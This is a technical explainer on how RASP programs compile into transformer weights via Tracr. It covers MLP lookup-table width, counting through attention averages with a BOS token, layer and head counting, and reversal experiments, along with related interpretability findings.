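A compiler has to set the MLP's width. This is easier for Tracr than in the general case because its vocabulary and maximum input length are finite, so every s-op has a finite set of possible values. Tracr lists those values before it builds any weights and can then store most functions as tables.

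### Counting hidden units in a lookup table

For a single categorical input with k possible values, the lookup table needs k hidden units. The first matrix copies the one-hot vector, and the second maps each value to its output. The ReLU between them leaves the 0s and 1s unchanged, so a later head or MLP could build the same table into its own input matrix.

Two inputs do need the ReLU. Suppose each position holds its own letter and a letter that a head has copied from elsewhere, both from the alphabet a, b, c, d, and the program wants whichever comes later in the alphabet. Lindner and colleagues have the first layer of the MLP encode every pair of inputs, and the second layer look up the answer. One way to encode the pairs is to give each its own hidden unit, which adds the two matching slots and subtracts 1. If a position's own letter is b and the copied letter is d, the 16 units have these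 values before the ReLU:

| | copied a | copied b | copied c | copied d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **own a** | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| **own b** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **own c** | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| **own d** | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

After the ReLU, only the unit for (b, d) is nonzero, and the second matrix connects it to the output slot for d. Changing the second matrix lets the MLP compute any of the 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) functions that map two letters to one.

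With l inputs, each unit adds l slots and subtracts l − 1, and the table needs kˡ units:

| Inputs | 4 values each | 26 values each | 100 values each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 26 | 100 |
| 2 | 16 | 676 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 64 | 17,576 | 1,000,000 |

The same growth appears when transformers are converted into programs. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained modified transformers that convert directly into Python programs. Each MLP becomes a table of kˡ rows, where l is the number of inputs and k is the number of values each input can take. For the tasks in the RASP paper, they fixed the number of inputs at two. Each table therefore has 256 rows in their bracket tasks, where k is 16, and a third input would have raised that to 4,096.

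Many functions need far fewer units than the table. To test whether two letters are equal, number the letters and let d be the difference between the two numbers. Then

ReLU(d + 1) − 2 ReLU(d) + ReLU(d − 1)

is 1 if d = 0 and 0 for every other whole number. The first matrix can convert one-hot vectors into numbers, so three hidden units are enough for any alphabet.

But no trick works for every function. A table with 20 inputs of four values each has about 1.1 × 10¹² entries, and each entry takes two bits to specify. An MLP that reads 80 one-hot slots and writes to four has 85 numbers per hidden unit, including the offset, or 2,720 bits at 32-bit precision. Some of these functions therefore need at least 800 million hidden units, because a smaller MLP doesn't have enough possible settings to represent them all.

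### Numbers, comparisons and reciprocals

For numerical inputs, Tracr's first layer sorts the value into a bucket and its second layer assigns an output to each bucket. Suppose an s-op can be 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 or 1, and the program takes its reciprocal. The output starts at 4 and drops by 1 at each of three thresholds placed between the known values. Each drop is a steep ramp made from two ReLU units, so the function takes six units, or 2(m − 1) for m known values. The output is flat between ramps, so a small error in the input doesn't change it. For example, an input of 0.26 still gives 4.

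Neither a reciprocal nor a comparison adds to a RASP layer count if it follows an aggregate, because every transformer layer already has an MLP after its heads. The real price depends on the function. The program for interleaved brackets checks whether a running balance, stored as a fraction of the tokens so far, is below zero. On inputs of up to n tokens, the negative balance closest to zero is −1/n. Two hidden units can separate it from zero:

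ReLU(−nx) − ReLU(−nx − 1)

This is 1 for every balance of −1/n or less and 0 for every balance of zero or more. The width stays at two at any input length, but the weights grow with n, and so does the effect of any error in the fraction. At 1,000 tokens, an error of 0.0005 in a balance of zero can move the answer halfway to "negative".

A reciprocal needs more hidden units. RASP uses one to turn an average back into a count, and for counts up to 1,000 the bucket method takes 1,998 hidden units. Language models often make the hidden layer four times as wide as the residual stream, so a model with a 1,024-dimensional stream would use almost half of one MLP for this operation. Precision is the harder problem, because the inputs 1/1,000 and 1/999 differ by about a millionth and the output has to change by 1 between them. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language-model training, both inputs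 round to the same number.

Accepting some error greatly reduces the width the MLP needs. An MLP can approximate 1/x with straight segments, using one hidden unit per segment, and 49 segments keep the error below 0.4 from 1/1,000 to 1. A later MLP would still have to round the result if a selector needed an exact count. The segments don't help with precision, since the curve is just as steep.

Nobody has a count like these for the messier functions in trained models. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Layerwise FFN Width Allocation in Transformers*, assume that an MLP's squared error shrinks in proportion to w^(−3/D), where w is the hidden width and D is the number of dimensions in which the input vectors effectively vary. With D = 12, halving the squared error would take 16 times the width. They don't fit this rate to the error of individual layers.

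### Merging a chain of operations

Consecutive elementwise operations together form another function of the values stored at one position. A single MLP can therefore compute a chain of them of any length, and Tracr merges consecutive elementwise operations before it assigns components to layers.

Merging saves layers but can increase width. Suppose a position holds four letters from a four-letter alphabet, and the program checks whether the first two are equal or the last two are equal. With a full table for each step, the two equality tests take 16 hidden units each in one MLP, and the "or" takes four in the next, for a total of 36. A single merged table needs 256 units, one for each combination of four letters. A RASP layer count always assumes the merged version and ignores the extra width.

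### The sandwich transformer

Weiss and colleagues also used RASP to explain the results of an experiment on the order of a transformer's sublayers. In *Improving Transformer Models by Reordering their Sublayers*, Press, Smith and Levy (2019) trained 20 language models, each with the 16 attention sublayers and 16 MLPs of a 16-layer transformer in random order. Each attention sublayer contains all the heads of one layer. The standard alternating order had an average perplexity of 18.65, and seven of the shuffled models did at least as well. Perplexity is lower when a model gives the correct next word a higher probability. They also trained 20 random models with unequal numbers of attention sublayers and MLPs. Across all 40, the models that beat the standard average tended to have more attention in the first half and more MLPs in the second.

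Press and colleagues then designed the "sandwich transformer", which moves some attention sublayers to the start and the same number of MLPs to the end and keeps the alternating order in between. With six of each moved, the average perplexity fell to 17.98 with no extra parameters. They wrote that they had no explanation for the improvement.

In Weiss and colleagues' account, a position holds only its own token and position number before the first aggregate, and repeated elementwise operations can't add information. Early attention sublayers can bring in information from other positions, even if they select it by simple rules. Later MLPs can then process it and prepare the keys and queries for more complicated selections.

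The MLP that marks each x in Tracr's program for the fraction of x's is wasteful because it runs before any working head, and the one-hot embedding already has a slot with exactly that information. An embedding can store any function of a single token, if it has room. An early MLP can still be useful for combining a token with its position, which the embedding can't do.

The argument explains why a model might waste MLPs at the start, but it fits the rest of the evidence less well. Three of the seven successful shuffled models began with an MLP, and one of them began with three in a row. Press and colleagues also trained a model with all 16 attention sublayers first and all 16 MLPs last. No MLP in that model can compute the inputs to a selector, which rules out many RASP programs. Yet its perplexity was 18.82, about the same as the standard model's. In machine translation, where each position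 also starts with only its own token, the sandwich order made no significant difference.

The six MLPs at the end of the sandwich are an even bigger problem for RASP. No attention comes between them, so in RASP they amount to one elementwise operation, and five of them should be redundant, like a row of MLPs at the start. The extra MLPs can be useful only because real MLPs have limited width, so several in sequence can compute functions that one can't. RASP leaves out this limit, so it can't explain the top half of the sandwich by itself.

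### Later evidence on where MLPs help

Later experiments support the importance of early attention but give conflicting results about early MLPs. *First Attentions Last* (2025) found that removing the first attention sublayer from a language model raised perplexity far more than removing any later one. We would expect this if the first heads gather information for all later layers, but removing part of a trained model also disrupts later layers that learned to rely on it.

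In *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*, Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem by training models from scratch. They removed the MLPs from some layers and widened the others to keep the parameter count the same. In a 40-layer model with 1.2 billion parameters, concentrating the MLPs in the middle 70 per cent of layers improved benchmark results by an average of 1.29 per cent over the standard design. The gain was 0.69 per cent with the MLPs in the first 70 per cent of layers and 0.52 per cent with them in the last 70 per cent. So early MLPs seem partly dispensable, as Weiss and colleagues would predict, but so do the final ones, which the sandwich design favours. The pattern was also unstable, since the best arrangement in a smaller 40-layer model kept MLPs in the first 90 per cent of layers.

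Other results favour early MLPs. Mudarisov and colleagues report that Bayat and colleagues moved MLP width from later layers to earlier ones in a 440-million-parameter model, and perplexity fell from 16.28 to 14.44 with the same parameter count and computation. Mudarisov and colleagues also measured seven pretrained models and found that the early MLPs generally rearranged the token vectors the most, after correcting for the vectors' lengths. Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026), in *Variable-Width Transformers*, got their best results with wide layers at both ends and narrow ones in between, but they also changed the width of the attention sublayers, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of the MLPs.

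None of this refutes the narrow version of the argument, because even the first MLP in Bayat's models comes after an attention sublayer and can already use information from other positions. But RASP doesn't imply a general rule of attention early and MLPs late, and the newer experiments don't support one.

Transformers can work without MLPs if they have more attention layers instead. In *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (2026), a model without MLPs had a loss 0.47 nats higher than a model of the same depth with them, or 60 per cent higher perplexity. But the model with MLPs had 87 million parameters and the other had only 24 million. When the attention-only model was made deeper to match the parameter count, the gap was about 0.006 nats in the two pairs of runs that trained stably. At equal computation, the model with MLPs still had a loss 0.26 nats lower.

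Attention can replace an MLP because softmax is also nonlinear. If a head attends only to the current position, with score s, and the BOS token §, with score 0, the current position gets a weight of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which is the S-shaped response of Hornik's hidden units. Each such head replaces only one hidden unit, so the table for two letters would take 16 heads.

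## How does selector_width count when attention can only average?

The attention weights in each row add up to 1, so if every position holds the value 1, a head's average is 1 however many positions the selector picks out. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) gives the example of a 3-by-3 grid of coloured cells, written as [6, 6, 0, 3, 7, 0, 4, 3, 6]. Colour 6 occurs three times, so giving each matching cell a weight of 1 would produce a total of 3. Softmax instead gives each one a weight of 1/3, for a total of 1. The paper suggests that this is why a standard transformer failed to learn the counting task.

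Averages preserve proportions. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that a transformer with neither position encodings nor a causal mask can't count, because it represents "10" and "1100" identically. In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) make the same argument about any input written out twice, and add that marking a single position removes the obstacle. The mark occurs only once, so its proportion depends on the input's length.

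### Adding one marked position

Suppose a selector picks out w positions. Add one marked position to the selection, and give it the value 1 and every other position the value 0. The average is then

x = (1 + 0 + … + 0) / (1 + w) = 1 / (1 + w)

and an MLP can recover the count as w = 1/x − 1.

If the input starts with the BOS token §, then § can be the marked position. Weiss and colleagues implement selector_width this way, using "or" to add position 0 to the selector. On "§aba", with the selector that matches equal letters, the calculation is:

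| Query | Positions selected | With § added | Average of [1, 0, 0, 0] | 1/x − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a (1)** | 1, 3 | 0, 1, 3 | 1/3 | 2 |
| **b (2)** | 2 | 0, 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| **a (3)** | 1, 3 | 0, 1, 3 | 1/3 | 2 |

This takes one head, and the MLP in the same layer does the arithmetic. The head can implement the "or" by adding the two conditions' scores, because § never equals a letter and so no key can satisfy both conditions for a letter's query.

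Lindner and colleagues have Tracr compile selector_width directly into one attention layer and one MLP, without going through the RASP program. The head uses the selector's usual scores but raises the score of § from 1/2 to 1, so that § always gets the same share as each selected position. Its value comes from the residual stream dimension that already holds a 1 at § and a 0 elsewhere, so no earlier layer has to prepare it. The MLP computes the count as 1/x − 1, where x is the head's output, then clears the result at § to keep that position neutral for later heads. If a row selects nothing, § gets all the weight, so x is 1 and the count is 0.

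### Counting without a BOS token

In "aba", position 0 holds an ordinary letter. Weiss and colleagues still use it as the marked position, but they need a second head to check whether the selector had already picked it out:

| Query | Positions selected | With position 0 added | Average of [1, 0, 0] | 1/x − 1 | Position 0 already selected? | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a (0)** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
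| **b (1)** | 1 | 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **a (2)** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

All three averages are 1/2, although the counts differ. Subtracting 1 gives the correct count for b, where position 0 was added, but not for each a, which had already selected position 0. The second head combines the selector with "the key is at position 0" using "and", and returns 1 if position 0 was already selected and 0 otherwise. The program adds this number back. Neither head depends on the other's result, so both fit in one layer. With §, the correction is the same in every row, so no head is needed to compute it.

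RASP's *length* uses the same method without the second head, because a selector that picks out everything always includes position 0. On "hey", the average of [1, 0, 0] over all three positions is 1/3, and its reciprocal is 3. With a causal mask, the three letters get averages of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so only the last one gets the correct length. The others get their position number plus one, which is also useful. The compiled networks in *Counting Like Transformers* compute 1/(i + 1) at every position i by averaging a marker at the start of the sequence.

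Yehudai and colleagues avoid the correction in a narrower task, counting how often the last token of the input occurs. The last token always selects itself, so it can be the marked position, and the average is 1/w. A histogram can't use this shortcut directly, because each letter would have to hold a 1 for its own query and a 0 for every other, and the values a head averages don't depend on the query.

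### Can the "or" without BOS be a single head?

Without §, position 0 may hold the same letter as the query, so one key can satisfy both sides of the "or". The impossibility result for "or" in Lemma F.1 seems to apply, since "same letter" doesn't factor into a test on the query and a test on the key. But Lindner and colleagues leave open cases where some combinations never occur, and this is one, because no input has two keys at position 0. Neither they nor Weiss and colleagues work out this case. The following derivation is new and unpublished.

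No single first-layer head can produce the required pattern. Three-letter inputs that end in a, with that last a as the query, show why. The embedding adds a letter vector to a position vector, so each key's score is the sum of a letter part and a position part. In "aaa", all three positions should get equal weight, so their position parts must be equal. In "baa", the b should get as much weight as each a because it is at position 0, so the letter parts for a and b must be equal too. But then the b in "aba" gets the same weight as each a, although it is neither an a nor at position 0.

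The program's other head has a problem as well, because it should select nothing in the row for b and softmax doesn't allow that without a neutral position.

Two heads are still enough for a histogram if they use different selectors. Both average [1, 0, 0, …], the s-op that marks position 0:

- The *same-letter head* selects every key that equals the query. Its average A is 1/w if position 0 holds the query's letter and 0 if it doesn't.
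- The *summed head* adds the scores for "same letter" and "position 0". If position 0 holds a different letter, it ties with the w matching letters, and the average B is 1/(1 + w). If position 0 holds the query's letter, it outscores everything else and B is 1.

The count is then 1/B − 1, plus 1/A whenever A isn't 0. On "aba", A is [1/2, 0, 1/2] and B is [1, 1/2, 1], so the counts are [2, 1, 2]. One layer with two heads can therefore compute histograms without §, as Weiss and colleagues predicted. However, a literal translation of their program doesn't achieve this.

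This repair works because every letter selects at least itself. If a selector can leave rows empty, an empty row and a full row would both give A = 1/n and B = 1 on an input of n letters, so the MLP couldn't distinguish a count of 0 from a count of n.

### A signal that shrinks with the count

Each extra position changes the average by less than the one before. Going from a count of w to w + 1 lowers x by 1/((1 + w)(2 + w)), or roughly 1/w² for large counts:

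| Counts | Averages | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1/2 and 1/3 | 0.17 |
| 9 and 10 | 1/10 and 1/11 | 0.009 |
| 99 and 100 | 1/100 and 1/101 | 0.0001 |
| 999 and 1,000 | 1/1,000 and 1/1,001 | 0.000001 |

The MLP has to stretch each of these differences back to 1. Yehudai and colleagues prove that a ReLU MLP precise enough to distinguish the counts needs a width proportional to the input length n. The bound makes sense if the MLP has to return exact counts, since each straight segment of its output can meet the curve 1/x at only two points. If approximate counts are enough, the number of segments grows only with the square root of n, from 49 for counts up to 1,000 to around 500 for counts up to 100,000.

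Stray attention also distorts the count. If the selected positions and § lead the others by a scaled score of g, and u positions are unselected, then

1/x − 1 = w + u e⁻ᵍ

Every unselected position adds a small amount to the count. At Tracr's lead of 100, the error is negligible. With a lead of 10, about 11,000 unselected positions add 0.5 to the count, enough to make it round to the wrong number.

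RASP can count another way when the property doesn't depend on the query. To count the opening brackets so far, a program can average a 1 for each opening bracket and a 0 for everything else, then multiply by the number of positions averaged. On "(()", the averages are 1, 1 and 2/3, and multiplying them by 1, 2 and 3 gives counts of 1, 2 and 2. Over 1,000 positions, each extra bracket changes the average by 0.001, whatever the count. The steps in selector_width are larger than this for counts below about 30 and smaller for counts above that. A single average can't count the letters that match the query's own letter, because each query needs a different set of 1s.

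Che, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Count*, derive a similar shrinkage for language models that count objects in images. In their simplified head, n of the M image tokens each contain an object and get r times the weight of a background token. The total weight on objects is nr / (M + n(r − 1)). With M = 100 and r = 10, the second object adds 0.078, but the tenth adds only 0.029. In the open-weight model Qwen3-VL-8B, they found that accuracy tended to be higher for counts whose internal representations were better separated, with a correlation of 0.78 across the numbers 1 to 10. This fits their account but doesn't establish that attention causes the errors. They also blame the model's division of images into patches, which can split one object between several tokens.

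### Two dialects treat counts differently

Zhou and colleagues restricted what a program can do with counts in RASP-L, their dialect for predicting which algorithms transformers learn. A program can compare counts from the same call to selector_width, or add or subtract 1, but it can't do general arithmetic with them. It also can't compare counts from separate calls, so it can't check whether there are more a's or b's by counting each letter with its own call.

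They had already banned most arithmetic on position numbers, and unrestricted counts would have bypassed the ban, because counting every available position under a causal mask gives each position its own number plus one. They also note that the weights for selector_width have to grow with the input length. They claim only that these restrictions are usable, not that they are the best.

In RASPy, the Python version of RASP in Rush and Weiss's tutorial, aggregate sums the selected values by default instead of averaging them. A histogram then takes one line, which adds a 1 for every matching letter. Rush and Weiss warn that RASPy may understate by a factor of 2 the number of layers an averaging transformer needs.

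A BOS token can greatly reduce the extra computation needed for a sum. Suppose a position selects three tokens that each hold the value 2, and the head also attends to the BOS token, §, which holds 0. The average is 6/4, or 1.5. The same head can average the marker for §, which gives 1/4. Dividing 1.5 by 1/4 gives the sum, 6. The MLP after the head can approximate this division, so the sum doesn't need a second attention layer, although it has the same precision problem as any other count.

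### Do trained models count with separator tokens?

Before RASP, researchers had noticed that many attention heads in BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, focus on the separator tokens that mark where text segments end. Kevin Clark and colleagues speculated in 2019 that heads do this when they have no useful information to add. Weiss and colleagues suggested that separators might also help with counting, because a separator can supply a fixed signal whose strength in the head's output depends on how many other positions the head attends to.

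Attention to a separator isn't enough to show whether a head is counting or using the separator as a default. Tracr's networks use § for both, and only its attention score differs. Showing that a head counts would require evidence that the weight on the separator varies with the count and that later computations depend on that weight.

In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) examined a one-layer network trained on the histogram task. The attention weight on the BOS token differed between letters that occurred once, three times and five times. When they fed the MLP artificial mixtures containing more or less of the BOS vector, its predicted count changed accordingly.

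*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. To predict line breaks in text of a fixed width, the model tracks the number of characters in the current line. Several heads each attend only to the previous newline for a certain number of tokens, then spread their attention over the tokens that follow it. The heads switch at different distances from the newline, and their outputs add up to an estimate of the character count. Five heads in the first layer give an estimate with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

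The model counts with a separator here, but it doesn't use the 1/(1 + w) formula. No single head covers the whole range, and because the model is counting characters, the heads adjust for token length. The researchers tested the mechanism by inserting "@@", a delimiter used in listings of code changes, into ordinary text. Some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one now attended to "@@" as well, and the model no longer predicted the line break reliably. They then tried 180 two-character strings. Most had only a moderate effect, and strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more.

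## How are layers and heads counted, with reversal as the example?

The number of layers a RASP program needs is the length of its longest chain of aggregates in which each one uses the result of the one before. The number of heads depends on how many aggregates share a layer. Weiss and colleagues work out both numbers with a short compilation procedure:

1. Start at the output and trace back through everything it depends on, until only tokens and indices are left.
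2. Turn each aggregate into an attention head. Place it in a later layer than all its inputs, which include its selector's keys and queries as well as the values it averages.
3. Place each elementwise operation in the earliest layer that has all its inputs.
4. If two aggregates in the same layer use the same selector, merge them into one head.

The predicted size (L, H) gives the number of layers and the largest number of heads in any layer.

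Steps 2 and 3 amount to giving every s-op a level:

- level(tokens) = level(indices) = 0
- level(f(a, b, …)) = the highest level among a, b, …, if f is elementwise
- level(aggregate(select(k, q, condition), v)) = 1 + the highest level among k, q and v

L is the level of the output. Elementwise operations don't raise the level, because they fit in the MLP after the heads. But a function that combines a token with its position before the first aggregate needs an extra layer, because the embedding can't compute it. The formula doesn't count this layer.

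H is the number of heads in the layer that has the most, as the double histogram shows. The task is to find, for each token, how many distinct tokens occur as often as it does. In the first layer, one head counts each token's occurrences and another checks whether the token has appeared before. In the second layer, a single head counts the first appearances of tokens with the same count. The program uses three heads, but its predicted size is (2, 2), which means a transformer with four heads.

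The procedure fixes L but can leave some choice over H. If no other operation uses an aggregate's result until late in the program, the aggregate can move to a layer with fewer heads.

### Reversal in two layers

To reverse an input of n letters, position i has to fetch the letter at position n − 1 − i. In RASP this takes one line:

reverse = aggregate(select(indices, length − indices − 1, ==), tokens)

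The line contains one visible aggregate, but length contains another, since RASP computes it by averaging a marker for position 0 over the whole input. Both length and length − indices − 1 are therefore at level 1. The outer aggregate uses that result for its queries, so it is at level 2. Each layer has one head, so the predicted size is (2, 1).

On "hey", the computation runs as follows:

| Step | Part of the network | h (0) | e (1) | y (2) |
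|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark position 0 | embedding | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average the marks over all positions | head, layer 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Take the reciprocal to get the length | MLP, layer 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Subtract the position number and 1 | MLP, layer 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy the letter at the resulting position | head, layer 2 | y | e | h |

The two MLP steps merge into one function, and the second layer's MLP has nothing to do. Neither head needs a BOS token, because no row of either selector is empty. The second selector picks exactly one position in each row, so its head copies letters without mixing them:

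| | key h (0) | key e (1) | key y (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **query h (0)** | F | F | T |
| **query e (1)** | F | T | F |
| **query y (2)** | T | F | F |

### Why one head in one layer isn't enough

A single first-layer head can't reverse both "car" and "card". Reversing "car" gives "rac", so at the second position the head must attend to the a. Reversing "card" gives "drac", so at the same position it must attend to the r. But a first-layer head computes each score from two tokens and their positions, and these are the same in both words. If the a outscores the r in "car", it also does so in "card".

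This argument assumes that the head must pick out one letter. In principle, a weighted average could carry the whole word. If the attention weight halves with each position, the total weight on a letter is a binary number whose digits show where the letter occurs, and an MLP could decode it. But an input of 100 letters needs 100 of these digits, and a 32-bit floating-point number has only 24 binary digits of precision.

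Enough extra heads can replace the second layer. For inputs of up to 100 letters, 100 heads could each fetch the letter at one fixed position while another head finds the length. The MLP would then choose the right letter for each position. This gives a size of (1, 101), but with a far wider residual stream and MLP. Neither (2, 1) nor (1, 101) has both the fewest layers and the fewest heads.

### An upper bound that leaves out width

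A program's predicted size is an upper bound for its task, because a smaller program might do the same task. For example, if every input had exactly five letters, the mirror position would be 4 − indices and reversal would take one layer. Weiss and colleagues write in their conclusion that a RASP program reveals the "minimum number of layers" required, which is true for that program but not necessarily for the task.

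A stronger result holds for C-RASP, the dialect limited to counts and true/false values. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) restates an earlier theorem that a C-RASP program of depth k can define a language (a set of strings) if and only if a fixed-precision transformer of depth k can recognise it. The theorem allows lower bounds on transformer depth, but these require a proof that no shallower program defines the language, because a single program gives only an upper bound.

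The same paper gives the transformer's width as twice the number of variables in the program plus a constant. This is also an upper bound, since encodings that let variables overlap slightly might save space. RASP's (L, H) does not include the width of the MLP. It also leaves out the width of the embedding, as Weiss and colleagues note for their nested-bracket program.

For reversal, the width depends heavily on the encoding. If the inputs have up to 100 letters from an alphabet of 100, one-hot vectors for the token, position, mirror position and output letter take 400 dimensions in total, and the second head needs key vectors with 100 entries.

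A compact version stores each position as a number and its square. The second head can then use two-dimensional keys and the score 2qk − k², from the earlier discussion of narrow heads, to find the position nearest to n − 1 − i. The residual stream needs just over 200 dimensions, nearly all for the input and output letters. The MLP needs 198 hidden units to turn 1/n into n with the bucket method. Both versions have size (2, 1), but only the compact one would fit in the 256-dimensional networks that Weiss and colleagues trained.

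### Compilers often add layers

An automatic compiler may produce a larger model than the counting procedure gives. Tracr assigns operations to layers by finding the longest path from the input to each operation, then uses further heuristics to combine blocks that can run in parallel. Lindner and colleagues describe the result as correct but sometimes suboptimal, and suggest that a constraint solver could do better. Sun and Toneva (2026) also report in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that these heuristics often produce more layers than a program needs.

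Tracr's program for the fraction of x's has one aggregate, so the counting procedure gives one layer, but the compiled network has two because it uses a redundant MLP to mark each x. The first attention sublayer and the last MLP do nothing. If a compiler handled the marker for position 0 the same way, reversal would take three layers.

Extra layers and heads don't have to change the algorithm. Sun and Toneva wrote six RASP programs that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, and compiled each into a transformer. For each program, they trained 100 networks with two to six layers and two to eight heads. To keep the algorithm the same, they trained each network to respond as the compiled one did when they swapped values from one input into the computation for another. All 600 networks reached at least 96 per cent accuracy. So the size of a trained network limits how large its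 algorithm can be, but the algorithm may use only a small part of the network.

### How Weiss and colleagues tested the predictions

Weiss and colleagues tested their predicted sizes on eight tasks: reversal, histograms with and without a BOS token, double histograms, sorting, listing tokens by frequency, and the PTF task for one and for two kinds of bracket. They first trained transformers of the predicted size, then smaller ones to see whether accuracy fell. The sizes were:

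- (L, H), the predicted size
- (L, H − 1), with one head fewer per layer
- (L − 1, H), with one layer fewer
- (L − 1, 2H), with one layer fewer but twice as many heads per layer

The last size helps show whether a drop in accuracy comes from losing a layer or from having fewer heads in total. A transformer divides its embedding among its heads, so Weiss and colleagues also doubled the embedding width for this size to avoid making each head narrower.

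The other networks had an embedding width of 256, and all had 512 hidden units in each MLP. For each task and size, the researchers trained four networks for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), one for each combination of two learning rates and two rates of learning-rate decay. Each task had 50,000 training, 1,000 validation and 1,000 test sequences, with lengths from 0 to 100.

Tokens were drawn uniformly from an alphabet of 100 for reversal and sorting, and from one of 26 for the histogram and frequency tasks. For the bracket tasks, the sampling favoured strings that could still be balanced, since otherwise most of the correct labels would have been F. Accuracy is the percentage of output positions with the correct token.

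"Thinking Like Transformers" also reports a separate experiment that used attention supervision on three tasks: double histograms, sorting, and listing tokens by frequency. Each task had its own network, which trained for 250 epochs with an added penalty for differences between its attention weights and the program's selectors. This tests whether a transformer can carry out the written program when trained to do so, whereas the main experiment lets each network find its own solution.

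### What the tests can show

High accuracy at the predicted size confirms that the size is sufficient for inputs of up to 100 tokens at the widths tested, but it doesn't show that the network runs the RASP program. High accuracy at a smaller size, as happened with sorting, shows that the task doesn't need the predicted size.

Low accuracy at a smaller size is weaker evidence. Training may have missed weights that work, since four runs of 100 epochs are a small search. A network with fewer layers also has fewer parameters, which may make it harder to train even if the program's last layer isn't necessary. We need an argument about a small network's possible weights, like the one about "car" and "card", to show that it can't do a task.

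The experiments also test depth more thoroughly than head count. Most of the programs have H = 1, and a transformer can't have zero heads, so only three tasks have results with one head fewer: histograms without a BOS token, double histograms and listing by frequency.

Accuracy per token can overstate how reliably a network reverses whole sequences. If each letter has a 99.9 per cent chance of being correct and errors are independent, the network reverses only about 90 per cent of 100-letter inputs without a mistake. The test inputs also have the same range of lengths as the training inputs, so the results don't measure accuracy on longer inputs.

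### Reversal fails with one layer

For reversal, the average accuracy over four runs dropped sharply when Weiss and colleagues removed a layer:

| Size | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| (2, 1), as predicted | 99.9% |
| (1, 1) | 23.1% |
| (1, 2), with a doubled embedding | 41.2% |

Guessing among 100 letters would give about 1 per cent accuracy, so the one-layer networks had learned something useful. But none of the four single-head networks can have come close to solving the task, because their accuracies add up to only 92.4 per cent. The two-head average is less conclusive, since a mean of 41.2 per cent could come from four similar networks, or from one near-perfect network and three at around 22 per cent.

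Reversal is one of the stronger cases for the predicted depth because the argument about "car" and "card" explains why a single head fails. The argument doesn't rule out two heads in one layer as directly, since an MLP could combine their outputs. Still, two heads are far fewer than the 101 in the construction above, and neither can use the other's result.

### A different way to find the length

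Weiss and colleagues also examined the attention patterns of a trained (2, 1) network on "abcde". The second head attended to the mirror-image positions, exactly as the program's selector does. The first head should have spread its attention evenly over the input, but it attended more to the last position. They concluded that the network had probably learned another way to compute the length, but did not identify it.

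The first head might copy the last position's number, n − 1. Subtracting i from this gives the mirror position without a reciprocal. To find the last position, the head only needs scores that rise along the input. If each score is 5 higher than the one before, the last position gets 99.3 per cent of the weight, and the average position number falls short of n − 1 by less than 0.01. This method is also less sensitive to small errors, because the last position numbers for inputs of 99 and 100 letters differ by 1, while the averages in the RASP program differ by only 0.0001.

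In the first layer, a softmax head can pick out the last position, although RASP's select can't. An attention pattern on one input doesn't show what information the head copies, so the pattern is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

### Reversal under a causal mask

Under a causal mask, the reversal program gives the wrong answer because, as Lindner and colleagues point out, computing the length requires attending to future tokens. On "hey", the three positions compute lengths of 1, 2 and 3. Subtracting the position number and 1 gives 0 each time, so every position copies the first letter and the output is "hhh". No other program can reverse the string under this mask, because the first position should return y but can't receive any information about it, however many layers the network has.

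A causal model can still reverse a word if it writes the answer after the input. Suppose the input is "hey|", where the separator | is at position 3. The model should predict y at the separator, then e, then h. At position i, it should predict the letter at position 2s − 1 − i, where s is the separator's position. For i = 3, that is position 2, which holds the y. One head can find s by selecting the separator, and a head in the next layer can fetch the letter, so the predicted size is again (2, 1).

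The mask changes other programs only if they look ahead. The programs for the PTF task work unchanged, because they label each prefix using only the positions up to its end. The histogram program does look ahead, so with the mask it produces a running count. On "hello" it returns [1, 1, 1, 2, 1], since the first l can't attend to the second. The later dialects of Zhou and colleagues and Huang and colleagues build the mask into the language, so programs written in them can't look ahead.

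### Later attempts to learn reversal

When Friedman and colleagues trained transformers that convert directly into Python programs, their best model for reversal had three layers and eight heads, compared with two layers and one head in RASP. This doesn't contradict the upper bound, because their networks are more restricted than ordinary transformers. For example, their categorical heads attend to exactly one position, so they can't average a marker over the whole input to find its length. Training is also harder when every choice in the program must be discrete. The model may therefore be larger because programs in this form are hard to find, rather than because reversal itself is hard.

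In *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024) trained transformers with one layer and one head to reverse strings of a's and b's. They used 28,000 training pairs, with input lengths of either 21 to 30 or 31 to 40, and trained for up to 400 epochs. The networks reversed whole strings perfectly or almost perfectly at lengths within the training range, which seems at first to contradict the need for two layers.

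But these were sequence-to-sequence transformers, which have an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output one token at a time. The decoder attends to the encoder's results, so one attention step can use the output of another even at depth 1. The task was also easier than the 2021 version because it used only two letters and each training range covered ten lengths, so a given position had only ten possible mirror positions.

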